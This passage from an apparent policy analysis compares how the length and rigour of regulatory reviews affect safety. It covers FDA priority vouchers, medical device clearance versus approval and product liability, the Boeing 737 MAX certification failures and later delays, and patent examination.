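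Makary defended the programme in an FDA (2026) announcement, saying that it "cuts out idle time". That would be a gain if the time saved was idle. The agency also maintains that voucher drugs must meet the same standards as any others. Peter Pitts, a former FDA official who wants to abolish the programme, nevertheless took the rejection of bitopertin as a sign that a voucher does not guarantee approval.

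The FDA did not consult an outside advisory committee on Foundayo, saying the application raised no controversial issues. That may be right for a drug with large trials behind it, but Carpenter and colleagues suspected that reviewers cut short outside advice, among other things, when deadlines were close.

### The programme's status in late 2026

Makary left the FDA in May 2026, and the agency has awarded no vouchers since. On November 12 Reuters reported, based on six anonymous sources and internal documents, that the FDA had shelved the programme. The council had gone dormant, and new requests for vouchers were not advancing, according to the report (BioSpace, *FDA's commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*). An FDA spokesperson told BioSpace that work on the programme was ongoing, and the health department also denied that it had ended (McGovern,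 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*).

Nine drugs with vouchers still await a decision. They may return to the ordinary timetable, according to Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews* (2026). Compass Pathways, which hopes to sell psilocybin for depression, completed its application three days before the Reuters report.

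### Too early to judge safety

The FDA approved the first voucher drug in December 2025 and the twelfth in October 2026, so patients have used most of them for only a few months. Twelve drugs are also too few to show any but a large effect. At the 23% rate of safety actions that Doernberg and colleagues found, about three of the 12 would eventually have one. If the voucher doubled the risk, about five or six would, but even at the 23% rate, five or more of 12 drugs would have a safety action about 12% of the time by chance.

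These 12 also differ from typical new drugs. Doctors already had experience with Augmentin XR, Wegovy, Hernexeos and the gene therapy Casgevy, and the FDA was approving a new manufacturing arrangement, a higher dose or a new group of patients. A good safety record for these products would be little evidence that a two-month review is safe for an entirely new drug. The pancreatic cancer drug Rasonque had a voucher, but McGovern reports that its review bypassed the council and took about as long as is usual for breakthrough cancer drugs.

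A bad record would also be hard to interpret, because Hernexeos and Otarmeni received both a voucher and accelerated approval. If either proves harmful or ineffective, the cause may be the short trials rather than the short review.

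## Medical devices: two review routes and two liability rules

The FDA has two main routes for reviewing medical devices. Premarket approval usually requires a clinical trial, and it bars most lawsuits by injured patients under state law. 510(k) clearance, which is for devices similar to one already on sale, usually requires less evidence and generally does not bar those lawsuits.

### Approval and clearance

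Congress set up this system in 1976, after an outcry over a contraceptive device called the Dalkon Shield. According to the US Supreme Court's opinion in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), reports of serious infections and several deaths led to thousands of lawsuits, and many people concluded that lawsuits alone could not control dangerous devices.

The 1976 law sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers of low-risk devices, such as elastic bandages, generally only have to register. Moderate-risk devices, such as powered wheelchairs, usually need clearance, and high-risk ones, such as pacemakers, are supposed to get approval. But the law let devices already on sale stay on the market, and to protect competition it also admitted new devices that were "substantially equivalent" to them. This exception became the main route to market. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices under it and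 approved 32.

To win approval, a company must give reasonable assurance that its device is safe and effective. The Supreme Court put the average FDA review for approval at 1,200 hours. For clearance, laboratory tests and a description of the device are often enough, as Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) explain in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*. They add that trials for approval can be weak. In one sample of approved heart devices, only 27% of the supporting studies assigned patients to treatments at random.

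| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must show | Similarity to a device already on sale | Safety and effectiveness |
| Average time, first half of 2026 | About 156 days | About 599 days |
| FDA fee, financial year 2027 | $28,653 | $636,732 |
| Average FDA-related costs, 2010 survey | $24 million | $75 million |
| Lawsuits under state law | Mostly allowed | Mostly barred |

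The times come from MedTech Dive (2026), which notes that the average for approval had been about 402 days a year earlier and that a few unusually slow cases raised it. The fees, from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*, are tiny compared with the other costs of getting a device through the FDA. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, takes the cost figures from a survey of 204 mostly young companies, so the figures may not reflect large manufacturers' costs.

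Companies account for much of the wait. The FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) reports an average of 320 days to a decision for approval applications from the 2024 financial year that did not go to an outside panel. The FDA had the application for 171 of those days, and the company had it for the other 149. Some of these decisions were refusals that a company could answer with more evidence, which helps explain why final approval takes even longer.

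The FDA aims to decide 90% of these applications within 180 days of its own review time. At least 60% of the 2024 decisions came between day 175 and day 180, much as drug approvals cluster just before their deadlines. The FDA's figures do not include later safety problems, so they cannot show whether last-minute decisions are worse for devices too.

### How approval blocks lawsuits

In 1996 a doctor used a Medtronic balloon catheter to widen Charles Riegel's blocked heart artery. The label warned against using it in arteries as calcified as Riegel's and against inflating it beyond eight atmospheres. The doctor inflated it to ten, it burst, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. Riegel and his wife sued Medtronic under New York law, alleging faults in the catheter's design, label and manufacture.

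The FDA had approved the catheter in 1994, and the 1976 law bars states from imposing device safety requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* records that the Supreme Court ruled eight to one against the Riegels. A company needs the FDA's permission to make any change to an approved design that affects safety, so a state court that found the design negligent would be requiring something different from what the FDA had approved.

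In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed a lawsuit over a cleared device. Clearance establishes that a device is equivalent to an older one, not that it is safe, so there was no federal safety requirement for the lawsuit to contradict. Even for approved devices, patients may be able to sue if they allege that the company broke federal rules. In Riegel's case, the Court did not decide how far such "parallel" claims can go.

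These rules make lawsuits a poor measure of safety. Suppose a cleared device and an approved device each injure 200 people. If a quarter of those injured by the cleared device win compensation, but only one in 40 of those injured by the approved device do, the first company pays 50 claims and the second pays five. Judged by paid claims, the approved device looks ten times safer, although both devices injured the same number of people.

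A company that chose the longer route would therefore save on lawsuits even if the review prevented no injuries. Injured patients and their insurers would bear those costs instead, so the savings do not benefit society. Approval may also prevent injuries, but to find out, researchers have to count injuries rather than lawsuit costs.

### The DePuy hip

The ASR XL was an artificial hip in which a metal ball turned inside a metal cup. Its maker, DePuy, launched the ASR in the United States in 2005 after clearance, according to MedCity News (2010). *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, published in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, traces the implant's chain of similar devices back more than five decades through 95 earlier devices, including 52 hip-socket components. Each device had to resemble an earlier one, but small differences can add up over a chain that long.

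A new device can also inherit faults from the older device its clearance relied on. According to the *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices*, about 4% of cleared devices relied on a device that was under recall at the time. Devices whose predecessors had been recalled were more likely to be recalled themselves.

DePuy withdrew the ASR XL hip implant in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand". In March 2010 it wrote to doctors about a high failure rate in Australia's registry of joint replacements. The registry for England and Wales then reported that about 13% of patients needed the implant replaced within five years, more than four times the rate for all artificial hips. DePuy recalled the device worldwide that August. In 2013 it agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle some 8,000 American lawsuits.

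The settlement is almost 50 times the $51 million difference between the average costs of approval and clearance in the 2010 survey. But under *Riegel*, approval would have protected DePuy from most of those lawsuits even if its clinical trial had missed the fault. The settlement therefore overstates what a better review would have been worth to patients.

A long enough trial could have found the fault. If 13% of ASR hips and about 3% of others fail within five years, a trial with 200 patients in each group would have roughly a 95% chance of detecting the difference. It would have had to follow them for five years, about as long as the hip was on sale in the United States. Waiting would have done other patients little harm, because they could have had one of the many hips that failed far less often. Instead, surgeons implanted an estimated 93,000 ASR hips.

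### Whether lawsuits reveal hidden dangers

Approval may also deprive regulators of information by blocking lawsuits. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, uses medical products as a model for regulating AI and argues that lawsuits by injured people reveal risks, which helps regulators write better rules. Sharkey considers this most useful for new technologies, when nobody knows enough to write good rules in advance. One of Sharkey's examples is fracking, which began while its effects on groundwater and health were uncertain.

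The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability* describes how Sharkey would apply this to approved products. A court would let a lawsuit proceed if it raised a risk that the FDA had not weighed when it approved the product. Companies would then have a reason to bring new safety evidence to the FDA. That could partly offset the incentive, found in the model by Figueroa and colleagues, not to look for harm.

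The DePuy hip supports only part of Sharkey's argument. Registry data revealed the high failure rate, and MedCity News was reporting a build-up of lawsuits in August 2010, months after DePuy had warned doctors. But the lawsuits also alleged that DePuy had known about design problems. Registry data can't show what a company knew, while a court can order the company to hand over internal documents. Lawsuits may matter more for devices that have no registry, but they can also mislead. In Riegel, for example, the doctor had ignored two warnings on the label, so the burst catheter was weak evidence of a defect.

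### Recall rates by route

Dubin and colleagues tracked recalls among 28,556 devices that reached the US market from 2008 to 2017. By the end of 2019, companies had recalled 27.1% of the approved devices and 10.7% of the cleared ones. After adjusting for time on the market and medical specialty, the recall rate for approved devices was 2.7 times that for cleared devices, and 7.3 times for the most serious class of recall.

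Earlier studies had reached the opposite conclusion. One found that 71% of the most serious recalls involved cleared devices, but that is less than their share of new devices, which is about 99%. Others probably counted each approved change to a device as a new device. Dubin and colleagues cite a study with nearly 6,000 approved devices over nine years, but they themselves counted 310 over ten. Leaving out the changes has a drawback too, because one approval can cover dozens of versions, and a fault in any of them counts against the original.

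The recall rate is higher for approved devices mostly because the FDA reserves approval for the riskiest ones. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026) interpret the result this way in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, and their data show that recall rates differ by type of device even within the same review route. Among cleared plastic surgery devices, companies recalled 4.1% of lasers and similar equipment but 14.6% of implants and fixation devices, although the second group had only 41 devices.

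Comparing devices within a specialty removes some of the selection. These rates come from Dubin and colleagues' counts.

| Specialty | Cleared devices recalled | Approved devices recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular | 474 of 3,785 (12.5%) | 38 of 115 (33.0%) |
| Microbiology | 81 of 718 (11.3%) | 8 of 41 (19.5%) |
| Orthopaedics | 578 of 5,375 (10.8%) | 1 of 24 (4.2%) |

The orthopaedic result is only weak evidence in favour of approval. If approved devices had the same 10.8% recall risk as cleared ones, a group of 24 would still have one recall or none about a quarter of the time. The cardiovascular comparison is also hard to interpret, because that specialty includes both pacemakers and blood pressure monitors.

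Recalls are also a crude measure of harm. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011) puts the DePuy recall in the middle of three severity classes, so a count of only the most serious recalls would leave it out.

### What happened when the FDA lightened its review

To deal with selection, Rogers tracks device types before and after the FDA moved them to lighter review and compares them with similar types whose review did not change. Companies found the timing of these moves hard to predict. Daily-wear soft contact lenses, for instance, moved from approval to clearance in 1994 after nearly a decade of waiting.

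The FDA moved 12 device types from approval to clearance on its own initiative. Patents and new device submissions rose by 140% to 337%, depending on the comparison group. Companies with the least experience of FDA review increased their submissions by about 850%, and the most experienced by about 50%. Rogers found no consistent change in serious adverse events, but the preferred comparison suggests a sizeable rise in hospital stays. Twelve device types are too few to rule out a real loss of safety. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, Fiedler described the safety results for this group in an earlier version of the study as mixed and somewhat noisy.

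The results were different for moderate-risk devices that moved from clearance to no review. Reported hospital stays linked to these devices were 61% to 71% lower than Rogers would have expected without the change. The price of outpatient procedures using the devices fell by 32% when an AI model matched devices to procedures, and by less than half that when professional medical coders did the matching.

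Rogers attributes much of the safety improvement to liability. A company with a cleared device could argue in court that it had complied with federal rules, and it lost that defence when the FDA stopped requiring clearance. Safety improved more at large companies, which have more assets to lose. Shavell's work on firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause would predict this. Another round of deregulation in 2015 covered devices that did not have this defence, and it did not improve safety.

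*Lohr* complicates this explanation because the Supreme Court ruled in that 1996 case that clearance did not bar state lawsuits, and the device types in this part of the study lost their review only afterwards. Rogers argues that many cleared devices still had substantial protection in the 1990s. If so, the improvement came from losing a partial defence. Moving a device type from approval to clearance today would remove the much stronger protection of *Riegel*, so it might give companies more reason to be careful than the 12 earlier moves did.

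The age of the technology also mattered. Rogers estimates that moving a device type from approval to clearance makes it less safe only if the type was introduced less than about 30 years earlier. For moves from clearance to no review, the threshold is about 63 years. Both thresholds are rough, because they come from straight lines fitted to uncertain estimates. They also apply only to device types that the FDA considers safe enough to move, and none of the evidence concerns radically new technology.

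### The cost of going first

The Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* summarises Ariel Stern's study of 30 years of FDA data. The first device of its kind spent about 34% longer in the approval process than the next company's version. That delay cost the first company about 7% of the product's expected lifetime revenue, and small companies were less likely to be the first to introduce a new kind of device.

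The FDA probably spends part of the extra time deciding what evidence a new kind of device needs. Later companies benefit from that decision without the same delay, so each company has a reason to let another go first. Stern suggests that the FDA could reduce the uncertainty by publishing guidance sooner. Some of the delay may still be worthwhile, since reviewers know least about the dangers of the first device of its kind.

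### Europe's faster route and its stricter law

Europe used to require less clinical evidence than the United States and let private certifiers decide whether companies could sell a device. *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* (Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister, 2014) found that new heart devices reached the European market three to seven years before the American one.

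In 2016 Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues compared the safety records of 309 devices. Of the 232 that Europe approved first, 27% later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of the 77 that the United States approved first. After adjusting for device type, review route, company size and time period, they found that devices approved first in Europe had 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls (plausible range 1.4 to 6.2).

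Stricter American review may have caught some faulty devices, but companies chose where to apply first, and one with weak evidence had good reason to start in Europe. The European group also included 103 devices that had no US approval, some of which the FDA might have refused. Adjusting for company size and device type does not remove this selection, so the study cannot show how much safer the same devices would have been under American rules.

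Earlier approval did not always mean earlier use. One of the researchers told TCTMD (*Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, 2016) that European doctors seemed to be waiting for the results of American trials before recommending new devices. If so, the gap in approval dates overstates how much sooner European patients got them.

The European Union has since moved closer to the American approach. Its Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in May 2021, requires more clinical evidence and also applies to devices already on sale. The certifiers could not recertify them all in time. In 2023, to avoid shortages, the EU extended the May 2024 deadline for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the law, partly by ending the five-year limit on certificates.

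Delaying a new product deprives patients of something they have never had, but Europe's queue threatened the supply of devices that hospitals already relied on. Many of these had long records of use, so another review was likely to reveal less about them than about a new device. Rogers's results on older device types are consistent with this.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Nearly all AI-enabled medical devices in the United States, such as software for detecting disease in scans, reach the market through clearance, often with little or no testing on patients. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) studied 950 of these devices in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Companies had recalled 60 of them a total of 182 times. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls.

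About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all cleared devices. Recently cleared devices can only have had early recalls, which inflates that figure. Lee and colleagues' estimates that adjust for this still show many early recalls, with 3.4% of devices recalled within one year and 8.2% within five.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, which seems to support more testing before release, but a later study weakens that case. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 903 devices and found that companies had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After they adjusted for other differences, a typical device's estimated chance of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7%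 with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely.

The kind of product made a bigger difference. Companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of standalone software. Standalone software may be safer, or companies may fix it with updates that don't count as recalls. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their study leaves out such updates.

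They suggest either requiring tests on patients before clearance or granting clearances that expire unless the company supplies further evidence. The second option would get devices to patients sooner, but it would work only if the FDA enforced the deadline more promptly than it withdrew the pregnancy drug Makena.

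## Aircraft certification: the Boeing 737 MAX and 777X

In the United States, airlines may not fly a new aircraft model until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves it. The FAA reviewed the Boeing 737 MAX for about five years and certified it in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system that the FAA had misunderstood forced the nose down. Congress responded by making certification stricter, and certification of Boeing's next models has run years late.

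### How the FAA certifies an airliner

*Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) describes three approvals. A type certificate covers the design, which the FAA checks through engineering data, inspections and tests. A production certificate lets the manufacturer build copies. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design.

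A manufacturer that modifies an existing model can apply for an amended type certificate without a nearly complete new investigation. The FAA can also waive some requirements if the manufacturer shows an equivalent level of safety. This avoids re-examining parts with a long safety record, but a new system can interact with old ones in unexpected ways. The MAX was the 12th derivative of the original 737, which dates from 1967, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

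The FAA also delegates much of the checking. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, the manufacturer's employees do certification work on the agency's behalf. They know the design better than outsiders do, but the manufacturer pays and promotes them. Congress has long encouraged delegation, and in 2018, weeks before the first MAX crash, it directed the FAA to make full use of delegation to reduce delays.

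After an aircraft enters service, the FAA can order airlines to inspect it, repair it or replace parts. In the worst cases it can ground the whole fleet.

### The five-year review

Boeing applied for an amended certificate for the 737 MAX in January 2012, according to the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020). The FAA granted it on March 8, 2017. The aircraft changed during the review because Boeing was still designing and testing it, whereas the FDA reviews a finished drug application.

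One of those changes was to the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, which made its nose pitch up in a sharp, high-speed turn. Airline pilots would not normally make such a turn, but the aircraft had to handle it safely to be certified. Boeing therefore added MCAS, software that moved part of the tail to push the nose down.

Boeing signed the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* in 2021 and accepted its statement of facts as true. At first, MCAS could act only in that turn, at about 60% to 80% of the speed of sound. Boeing later extended the range down to 20%, so MCAS could also act around take-off and landing.

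Two separate groups at the FAA needed to understand this change.

| | Airworthiness staff | Aircraft Evaluation Group |
|---|---|---|
| Question to answer | Does the design meet safety standards? | How much extra training do pilots need? |
| Did Boeing disclose the wider speed range? | Yes | No |
| What went wrong | The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments | The group approved light training based on outdated information |

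Boeing badly wanted the second group to require no more than Level B training, which a pilot who already flew the older 737 could finish on a tablet in a few hours. Level D training meant sessions in a full flight simulator. Airlines would have had to pay for those sessions and take pilots off their normal flights, making the MAX harder to sell. Boeing put the cost of simulator training at $243.6 million.

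In June 2015 Boeing told the Aircraft Evaluation Group that MCAS worked only in the high-speed turn. That was no longer true by August 2016, when the group provisionally chose Level B training. Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX discovered the change in a simulator that November and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". When a member of the FAA group asked him about the session soon afterwards, he did not mention the change. According to the statement of facts, Boeing also told the group to delete MCAS from its report, which determined what pilots' manuals and training had to cover. This account rests on Boeing's admissions, and a jury acquitted the pilot of fraud in 2022.

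In a later audit, the Department of Transportation OIG found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA's guidance also dealt poorly with new technology in an old model. The most important weakness was that MCAS could act on faulty data from a single sensor. Arab News' *US jury awards $49.5M to the family of a woman killed* reports that investigators found this had made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly in both crashes.

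### Why another year might not have helped

A "longer review" can mean one with more time, depth or independence. The MAX review lacked depth and independence far more than time. The Aircraft Evaluation Group needed one fact, which Boeing could have supplied in a short email. If the FAA had waited another year without asking new questions, the group would probably have made the same decision based on the same outdated briefing.

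In a deeper review, FAA engineers might have worked through what MCAS would do if its sensor failed at low speed. A more independent review would have relied less on Boeing to report its own changes. The inspector general found that the delegation arrangements did not ensure that Boeing's certification staff were independent enough. Engineers in the FAA office that oversaw them struggled to balance oversight with their own certification duties.

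Delegation explains only part of the failure. The FAA kept the training decision and still got it wrong, because its staff depended on Boeing for the facts. The airworthiness staff did know that the system could activate at low speeds, but didn't grasp how dangerous it could be. Ending delegation would have helped only if the FAA had also had enough expert engineers to do the work.

More time might also have helped. A Boeing pilot learned of the change by encountering it in a simulator, and more testing would have given FAA pilots more chances to do the same. The House committee's Democratic staff also list production pressure among the causes of the crashes, and a company in less of a hurry might have checked its assumptions about how quickly pilots would react. The staff conclude that two crashes of an aircraft that complied with the rules prove the system "fundamentally flawed". The crashes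 do show that compliance did not guarantee safety, but most of the changes that would have prevented them were specific, such as using a second sensor.

Correction after release also came too late. Grounding an aircraft after a crash can prevent only later crashes. The Lion Air crash in Indonesia killed all 189 people on board, and the FAA then learned what it had missed about MCAS. Airlines kept flying the MAX until an Ethiopian Airlines crash killed 157 people, 132 days after the first crash.

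### What the crashes cost

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months, until the FAA approved design changes and new pilot training in November 2020. Ten months into the grounding, in its results for 2019, Boeing estimated the cost at $18.6 billion. That consisted of $8.3 billion in compensation to airlines, $6.3 billion in higher costs of building the aircraft and $4 billion in abnormal production costs, mainly from halting and restarting its factory.

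Fines and payments to families added to these costs. The 2021 settlement, which let Boeing avoid prosecution for conspiring to defraud the FAA, was worth $2.51 billion. Most of this was compensation to airlines, and Boeing could count payments it had already made to them, so that part probably overlaps with Boeing's own cost estimate.

In May 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice decided that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up a proper programme to prevent fraud, according to the department's case page, *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. Under the department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing instead accepted a second penalty, more compensation for families and minimum spending on safety and compliance. The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025. An appeals court refused to revive it in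 March 2026, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026), and declined to rehear the case in May.

Boeing has settled nearly all the families' lawsuits. It accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash, so the juries in the remaining cases decided only the damages. They awarded $28.45 million in November 2025 and $49.5 million in May 2026. *USA, Boeing ordered to pay 29 million dollars in civil lawsuit* (Adnkronos, 2026) reports another award, of $29 million, in August 2026.

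| Cost to Boeing | Amount |
|---|---|
| Boeing's January 2020 estimate | $18.6 billion |
| 2021 settlement: penalty | $243.6 million |
| 2021 settlement: airlines | $1.77 billion (probably included above) |
| 2021 settlement: families | $500 million |
| 2025 agreement: second penalty | $243.6 million |
| 2025 agreement: families | $444.5 million |
| 2025 agreement: safety and compliance | At least $455 million |
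| Three jury awards | $107 million |
| Total, counting airlines once | About $20.6 billion |

The true total is higher, because this one leaves out private settlements and lost orders. Even so, the grounding clearly cost Boeing much more than the legal cases did. The two funds for families come to about $2.7 million per victim. At an assumed value of $10 million per life, the 346 deaths are a loss of about $3.5 billion, less than a fifth of Boeing's estimate of the grounding's cost.

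Boeing had a strong financial reason to avoid this outcome. Suppose that telling the FAA about MCAS would have forced Boeing to pay the $243.6 million for simulator training but would also have prevented the crashes. Withholding the information would then have been profitable only if the chance of such a disaster was below about 1.2%. Shavell's explanation for why companies are careless, that they cannot pay for the harm or that nobody will sue, does not fit Boeing well.

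The incentives of individual employees are a better explanation. The chief technical pilot wrote in 2014 that he would get the blame if Boeing lost Level B, at a cost of "tens of millions of dollars". An employee in that position feels pressure every day to keep training light, while the harm from a crash falls mostly on other people. The first criminal penalty was also a weak deterrent, because it equalled the $243.6 million Boeing had expected to save. A penalty has to exceed the gain to deter a company that might escape detection. The second penalty doubled the total.

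### Stricter reviews after 2020

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. According to Elias, it tightened FAA oversight of delegated staff and banned undue pressure on them. The Act required manufacturers to have formal systems for managing safety risks and the FAA to revise its rules on how pilots interact with cockpit systems. It also repealed two parts of the 2018 law that had pushed the agency to certify aircraft faster. Most of these changes concern the depth and independence of reviews, but they have coincided with much longer reviews.

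| Model | Early milestone | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 737-7, the smallest MAX | Test programme began in 2018 | Certified on August 3, 2026 |
| 737-10, the largest MAX | Boeing introduced it in 2017 | Certified on October 20, 2026, with deliveries due from 2027 |
| 777-9, the first model of the 777X | First delivery planned for 2020 | Not certified, with first delivery planned for 2027 |

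These delays were expensive. When the FAA approved the 737-10, airlines had 1,555 of them on order, more than 30% of Boeing's 737 MAX backlog, according to KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). In October 2025, Boeing recorded a $4.9 billion charge on the 777X. Reuters' *Boeing gets nod to start next phase of 777X certification trials* (2025) attributes more than $15 billion in total charges on the programme to repeated delays in certification and production.

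Airlines have had to keep older aircraft because of delays to the 777X. *Долгожданные Boeing 777-9 снова задерживаются* (2026), a Russian news report, reports that the first delivery to Lufthansa, the 777-9's first customer, has slipped from the first quarter of 2027 to the second. Even that date is not guaranteed, and Lufthansa will fly more of its four-engined Airbus A340s in the meantime. Passengers lose little safety from this because older airliners are also very safe. This is a reason to accept longer reviews for aircraft than for drugs that could save lives.

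### How much of the delay the FAA caused

Some of the delay came from fixing faults in the aircraft. During flight tests of the new 737s, Boeing found that the system that keeps ice off the engines could overheat in rare conditions. The FAA (2026) warns that this could weaken the structure around the engine inlet, and it required a redesign before approving the 737-7. The original MAX review had missed this danger, so Boeing will also fit the new system to MAX aircraft already in service. It had delivered more than 2,300 of them by June 2026.

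An engine seal is delaying the 777-9. GE Aerospace, which makes the engine, has to modify the seal, and the FAA must approve the change before Boeing can finish the tests for long flights far from an airport. Boeing would have had to fix the seal under any regulator, so the FAA is responsible only for any time it takes beyond what a competent check of the repair requires.

New requirements also contributed to the delay. Before certifying the 737-7, the FAA required updates to the flight-control software and to the system that warns pilots of problems, partly to satisfy the 2020 Act. Boeing says the FAA has demanded much more documentation and oversight since the MAX crashes, according to Up in the Sky's *Kan Boeing eindelijk verder met 777X?* (2025).

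In July 2026, Boeing's *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026) put flight testing of the 737-10 at 98% complete after 972 flights. But a final round of reviews of how Boeing had developed the aircraft's systems was only 60% finished, and Boeing was still submitting safety assessments. The last three months before approval were therefore probably spent mostly on documents. Reviewing these documents carefully matters because the FAA had failed to understand this kind of safety assessment for MCAS.

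Some of the cost may not recur. Boeing (2026) says that it now understands the requirements better and expects future programmes to move faster. The pandemic and supply problems, which were unrelated to certification rules, also contributed to the delays. Boeing has an interest in blaming the regulator, and the FAA in stressing the faults it made Boeing fix. A count of the days each side spent on the work, like the one the FDA publishes for medical devices, would largely show how much of the delay each caused.

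Without one, we can still work out how effective the stricter review would need to be. Another disaster like the MAX would cost roughly $23 billion, counting Boeing's costs but replacing its payments to families with a value of $10 million per death. If the stricter review caused half of the $15 billion in 777X charges, it would have to cut the chance of such a disaster by about 33 percentage points to pay for itself on this one aircraft. If it caused a tenth, a cut of about 6.5 points would be enough.

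The first requirement is implausibly high for an airliner, and even the second is demanding. But the calculation assigns the 777X all the costs of learning a new system that will also apply to later aircraft, and it leaves out the loss of trust in the FAA, whose approval other countries had relied on. The case for stricter review therefore depends on how many later aircraft it makes safer, and on whether Boeing is right that the next programmes will be quicker.

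As of late 2026, more delay seems likely. Boeing had completed only half of the 777-9's planned certification testing by July, despite more than 4,800 hours of test flights. In October it still expected the first delivery in 2027 (Boeing, 2026), but Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* describes certification as heading for another delay.

An even longer review of designs would not remove every danger either. In January 2024 a panel flew off a 737 MAX 9 in mid-air because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it in place. The approved design was sound, so only better control of production could have prevented the accident. The FAA responded by limiting Boeing to building 38 MAX aircraft a month, and raised the limit to 42 in late 2025.

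Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations from the MAX audit are also still open. One is to update the rules on modified aircraft to deal properly with new technology. The FAA has spent years reviewing individual models more closely but has not fully fixed the rules under which Boeing added MCAS to a 1960s design.

### Accidents after a limit on lawsuits

Small private aircraft provide rare evidence of how safety changes when manufacturers no longer face most lawsuits. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most suits against these manufacturers once an aircraft was more than 18 years old. Manufacturers had complained that they were paying for accidents involving planes they had built decades earlier.

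In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012) used the age limit to study accidents. The owner's right to sue the manufacturer ends when an aircraft turns 18, although the aircraft itself hardly changes at that age. Helland and Tabarrok found that accidents became less common once that right ended, the opposite of what would be expected if lawsuits made these aircraft safer.

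Helland and Tabarrok's explanation is moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else will pay for the damage. Private pilots decide whether to fly in bad weather, and owners decide how much to spend on maintenance. Once they or their families could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer, they had more reason to be careful. Helland and Tabarrok also found direct evidence that pilots and owners behaved more carefully.

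The result provides little evidence about whether lawsuits lead to better designs. The manufacturers had designed and sold these aircraft at least 18 years earlier, so ending their liability could not make the original design worse. A manufacturer planning a new model might still take more care if it expects to face lawsuits for the next 18 years. Measuring that effect would require comparing aircraft designed under different liability rules.

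The effect of lawsuits on safety also depends on who controls the risk. They are most likely to improve safety where the manufacturer controls it, and most likely to backfire where the user does. A passenger on a 737 cannot inspect its software or choose how its pilots train, so taking away the right to sue would not make passengers more careful and would only weaken one of Boeing's reasons for caution. Rogers's study of medical devices fits this distinction, because patients have little control over a device's design, and some devices became safer after their manufacturers lost a legal defence.

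## Patent examination: reviewers' hours and later lawsuits

A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention for a limited time. Before granting one, the US Patent and Trademark Office checks that the invention meets legal requirements, chiefly that it is new and not obvious. Examiners do not assess safety, but patents are relevant here because researchers have measured the hours examiners spend and compared the cost of adding more hours with the cost of later litigation. Most of the drug studies, by contrast, measure only how many months a review took.

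### The argument for light examination

An examiner spends an average of about 18 hours on an application, spread over two or three years. That time covers reading the application, searching for similar earlier inventions (prior art), writing any rejection and answering the applicant's arguments. Many invalid patents get through. Lemley (2001), in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, reports that courts found 46% of patents invalid when they reached a final judgment on validity.

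Lemley nevertheless argued against examining every application more thoroughly. The office was issuing about 150,000 patents a year, but at most 2% led to lawsuits and fewer than 0.2% reached trial. Lemley estimated that owners sued over or earned royalties from about 5%. They let nearly two-thirds lapse early by not paying the renewal fees. He argued that extra hours spent examining patents nobody will use are wasted, so it is cheaper to wait until a dispute shows which ones matter. Lawyers and experts on both sides will then spend hundreds or even thousands of hours on whether the patent is valid.

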